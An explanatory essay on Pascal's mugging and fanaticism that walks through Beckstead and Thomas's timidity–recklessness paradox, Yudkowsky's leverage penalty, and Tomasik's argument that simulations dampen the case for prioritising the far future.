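Fanaticism is the view that a large enough prize outweighs any certain good, however small the prize's probability. The remedies so far avoid it by changing how Ruth values outcomes or weighs probabilities. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas argue that every theory of this kind has at least one of three faults.

Suppose that Ruth is certain to get ten more years of happy life. Someone offers to exchange this for a 99% chance of a much longer life. She then gets further offers, each of a still longer life with a chance 1% lower than the one before. After 1,000 exchanges her chance is about 1 in 23,000, and after 5,000 it is less than 1 in 10²¹. If a long enough life can always make up for the next 1% reduction, she should accept every exchange. Provided her preferences are transitive, meaning that preferring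 A to B and B to C commits her to preferring A to C, she should also prefer the last gamble to the certain ten years. Beckstead and Thomas call a theory with this implication reckless.

If at some step no length of life would be enough, her theory is timid, as it was when she refused a 99.8% chance of saving a googolplex of people. Her only other option is to give up transitivity. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the argument gives everyday examples of timidity and recklessness. It would be timid to stay at home without toilet paper in case a car hits you on the way to the shops, and reckless to borrow £20,000 from a loan shark for a party because you have a lottery ticket. Beckstead and Thomas argue that no transitive theory can avoid both faults.

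The philosopher Hayden Wilkinson accepts fanaticism because he thinks the alternatives are worse. One of his arguments concerns Indology, the study of India's history and culture. Suppose Ruth judges an act by how good the world's whole history, past and future, would be if she did it, and does not know how good life was in ancient India. If she rejects fanaticism, she may refuse a gamble now while knowing that she would accept it after learning about ancient India, whatever she learned. It seems absurd that she should have to do the research first, since she already knows what she would then decide.

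In *On two arguments for Fanaticism*, Russell (2021) finds this unpersuasive, along with a related argument by Beckstead and Thomas that people who reject fanaticism must let distant places and times affect their choices in strange ways. He argues that the general principles behind both arguments are inconsistent with fanaticism. The dispute therefore gives Ruth no easy way to justify either accepting or rejecting fanaticism. But the gambles in these arguments have known probabilities, whereas she has to judge for herself how likely the stranger's story is, and she may have been overestimating it.

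### Why the number of victims might cancel out

Hanson responded to Yudkowsky's original post by suggesting that the number of victims should itself lower the probability. Few people can be in a position to settle the fate of a great many others. If one person's act settles the fate of N people, at most about one person in N can be the one who decides. Let c be Ruth's credence that the rest of the stranger's account is right. The expected number of people she would save by paying is then at most:

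c × 1/N × N = c

If c is one in a billion, her five dollars saves at most a billionth of a life on average, whether N is a thousand or a googolplex, so the stranger gains nothing by naming a larger number. If ten people shared the decision, the result would be 10c, which still doesn't depend on N.

Yudkowsky calls this a leverage penalty. He thinks Ruth also needs the complexity penalty, because if every N had a probability of exactly 1/N, each would contribute one expected life and the sum would again be infinite. With both penalties, the sum should be finite.

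His objection is that the penalty seems to make some truths impossible to believe. Suppose the sky splits open and an enormous image of the stranger appears in the gap. Ruth might now believe that he controls her world. But if she initially gave herself one chance in a googolplex of being able to save a googolplex of people, she would need about 10¹⁰⁰ bits of evidence to change her mind, more than any human brain could take in. She would have to stay certain that he was lying about the lives. A physicist with the same starting point would have to reject a simple, well-confirmed theory of dark energy if it implied that our descendants could create a googolplex of people.

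The penalty doesn't rule out all very large stakes. Yudkowsky supposes that the 100 billion people who have lived so far might determine whether the universe will contain 10⁸⁰ centuries of life. He puts the prior probability of being in such a position at around one in 10⁶⁸, and about 226 bits of evidence can overcome that. If most of those centuries will be nothing like Ruth's, she gets that much evidence by looking around her room.

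Even for larger numbers, Ruth's behaviour may be more sensible than her beliefs. If the spectacle in the sky is a billion times more likely when the stranger is telling the truth, her probability rises from 1/N to a billion/N. Paying then saves a billion lives on average, so she should pay, whatever N is. Yudkowsky finds it odd that she would do this while almost certain that paying achieves nothing. He would rather treat the spectacle as a sign that his original probability was wrong and recalculate it. He says this is reasonable for people who cannot foresee everything their assumptions imply, but that he would have to see the evidence, not just imagine it. He calls the proposal his best current idea and says the problem is wide open.

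Elga's indifference principle does not require Ruth to regard herself as equally likely to be any of the people involved, because the stranger's victims need not have experiences like hers. Tomasik (2016), in *How the Simulation Argument Dampens Future Fanaticism*, written for the Center on Long-Term Risk, describes a version of the argument that compares only people whose experiences are like hers. A universe with room for N victims would probably also contain a huge number of people who meet an identical stranger who is lying, or who dream or hallucinate him. If the number of these false encounters increases in proportion to N, Ruth's chance of facing a real one is about k/N for some constant k, and N cancels as before. This version fits Elga's principle better, but it relies on a guess about how often such encounters would occur in universes nobody has observed.

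### Being one of many short-lived copies

Some people think tiny probabilities already dominate ordinary moral choices. The future could contain so many people that even a very small chance of improving it might matter more than anything one could do for people alive now. In Dylan Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (2021), a mugger in a pub asks for a pint. He relies on plausible facts about the long-term future and realistic credences about how everyday actions might affect it, so he needs no magic powers.

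Tomasik argues that the possibility of being simulated weakens this reasoning. Hanson recommended living more for today because simulations may be short, and Tomasik applies a similar thought to helping others. If Ruth is in a short simulation, an attempt to improve the far future achieves nothing, while helping her neighbours still works. He estimates how much more valuable it is to act for the far future than for the near future as:

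T·D / (E/N + F)

- E is the amount of experience on Earth in the near future, and N is the average amount that a civilization like ours will later produce by computation.
- F is the share of N that goes to detailed, short simulations of planets at our stage.
- T is how much more it matters to influence a unit of future experience, which may be more intense.
- D is a discount for how much harder it is to influence the far future reliably.

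For every real history there are F·N/E simulated ones, so the chance of being in the real one is 1/(1 + F·N/E). An act for the far future is worth T·D·N/E times as much as helping now if Ruth is in the real history, and nothing otherwise. Multiplying T·D·N/E by the chance that she is in the real history gives the formula. A larger future makes the act worth more if she is in the real history, but it also contains more simulations of people like her, so the ratio can never exceed T·D/F.

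Tomasik tentatively sets T at 10,000, D at one in 1,000 and F at one in a million. If N is 10³⁰ times E, acting for the far future would be 10³¹ times as valuable as acting for the short term if there were no simulations, and 10⁷ times as valuable if there were. He concludes that the far future probably still matters more, but by a much smaller factor than its advocates suppose.

With these figures there would be 10²⁴ simulated histories for every real one, so Ruth would be almost certain that she was simulated. Suppose she gives only a 10% probability to a world with these simulations and 90% to a world with none. If she follows CDT with halfing, she has about a 90% chance of being unsimulated, so acting for the far future keeps about 90% of its advantage. CDT with thirding gives much more weight to the world with the copies, so her chance of being unsimulated falls to about one in 10²³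 and the advantage of acting for the far future to 10⁸. EDT with halfing also reduces the advantage to 10⁸, because her decision to help her neighbours is evidence that all her copies will help theirs.

Tomasik prefers to count the copies because he thinks people should regard themselves as all of their copies at once, since the same reasoning determines what each copy does. He grants that someone who thinks of herself as only one copy can reply that she may be unsimulated, and that the far future then still dominates.

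Others may doubt that the number of simulations would increase with N. A civilization with a million times more computing power might not need a million times more simulations of its own past. If there were only 1,000 simulated histories for every real one, no matter how large the future was, F would be about one in 10²⁷ and acting for the far future would be about 10²⁸ times as valuable. Tomasik replies that nobody should be confident that F is so small. With his way of counting copies, even a 1% chance that F is one in a million limits the far future's advantage to a factor of about 10⁹.

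In *The Washout Argument Against Longtermism*, Schwitzgebel (2023) goes further and argues that no one can be justified in expecting a present act to have a non-negligible good influence over a billion years or more. One of his arguments is that any act has some chance of producing infinitely many unpredictable effects, good and bad, which would swamp its finite ones. If so, Ruth can't compare acts by adding up all their consequences, and the size of the future gives her no reason to neglect her neighbours.
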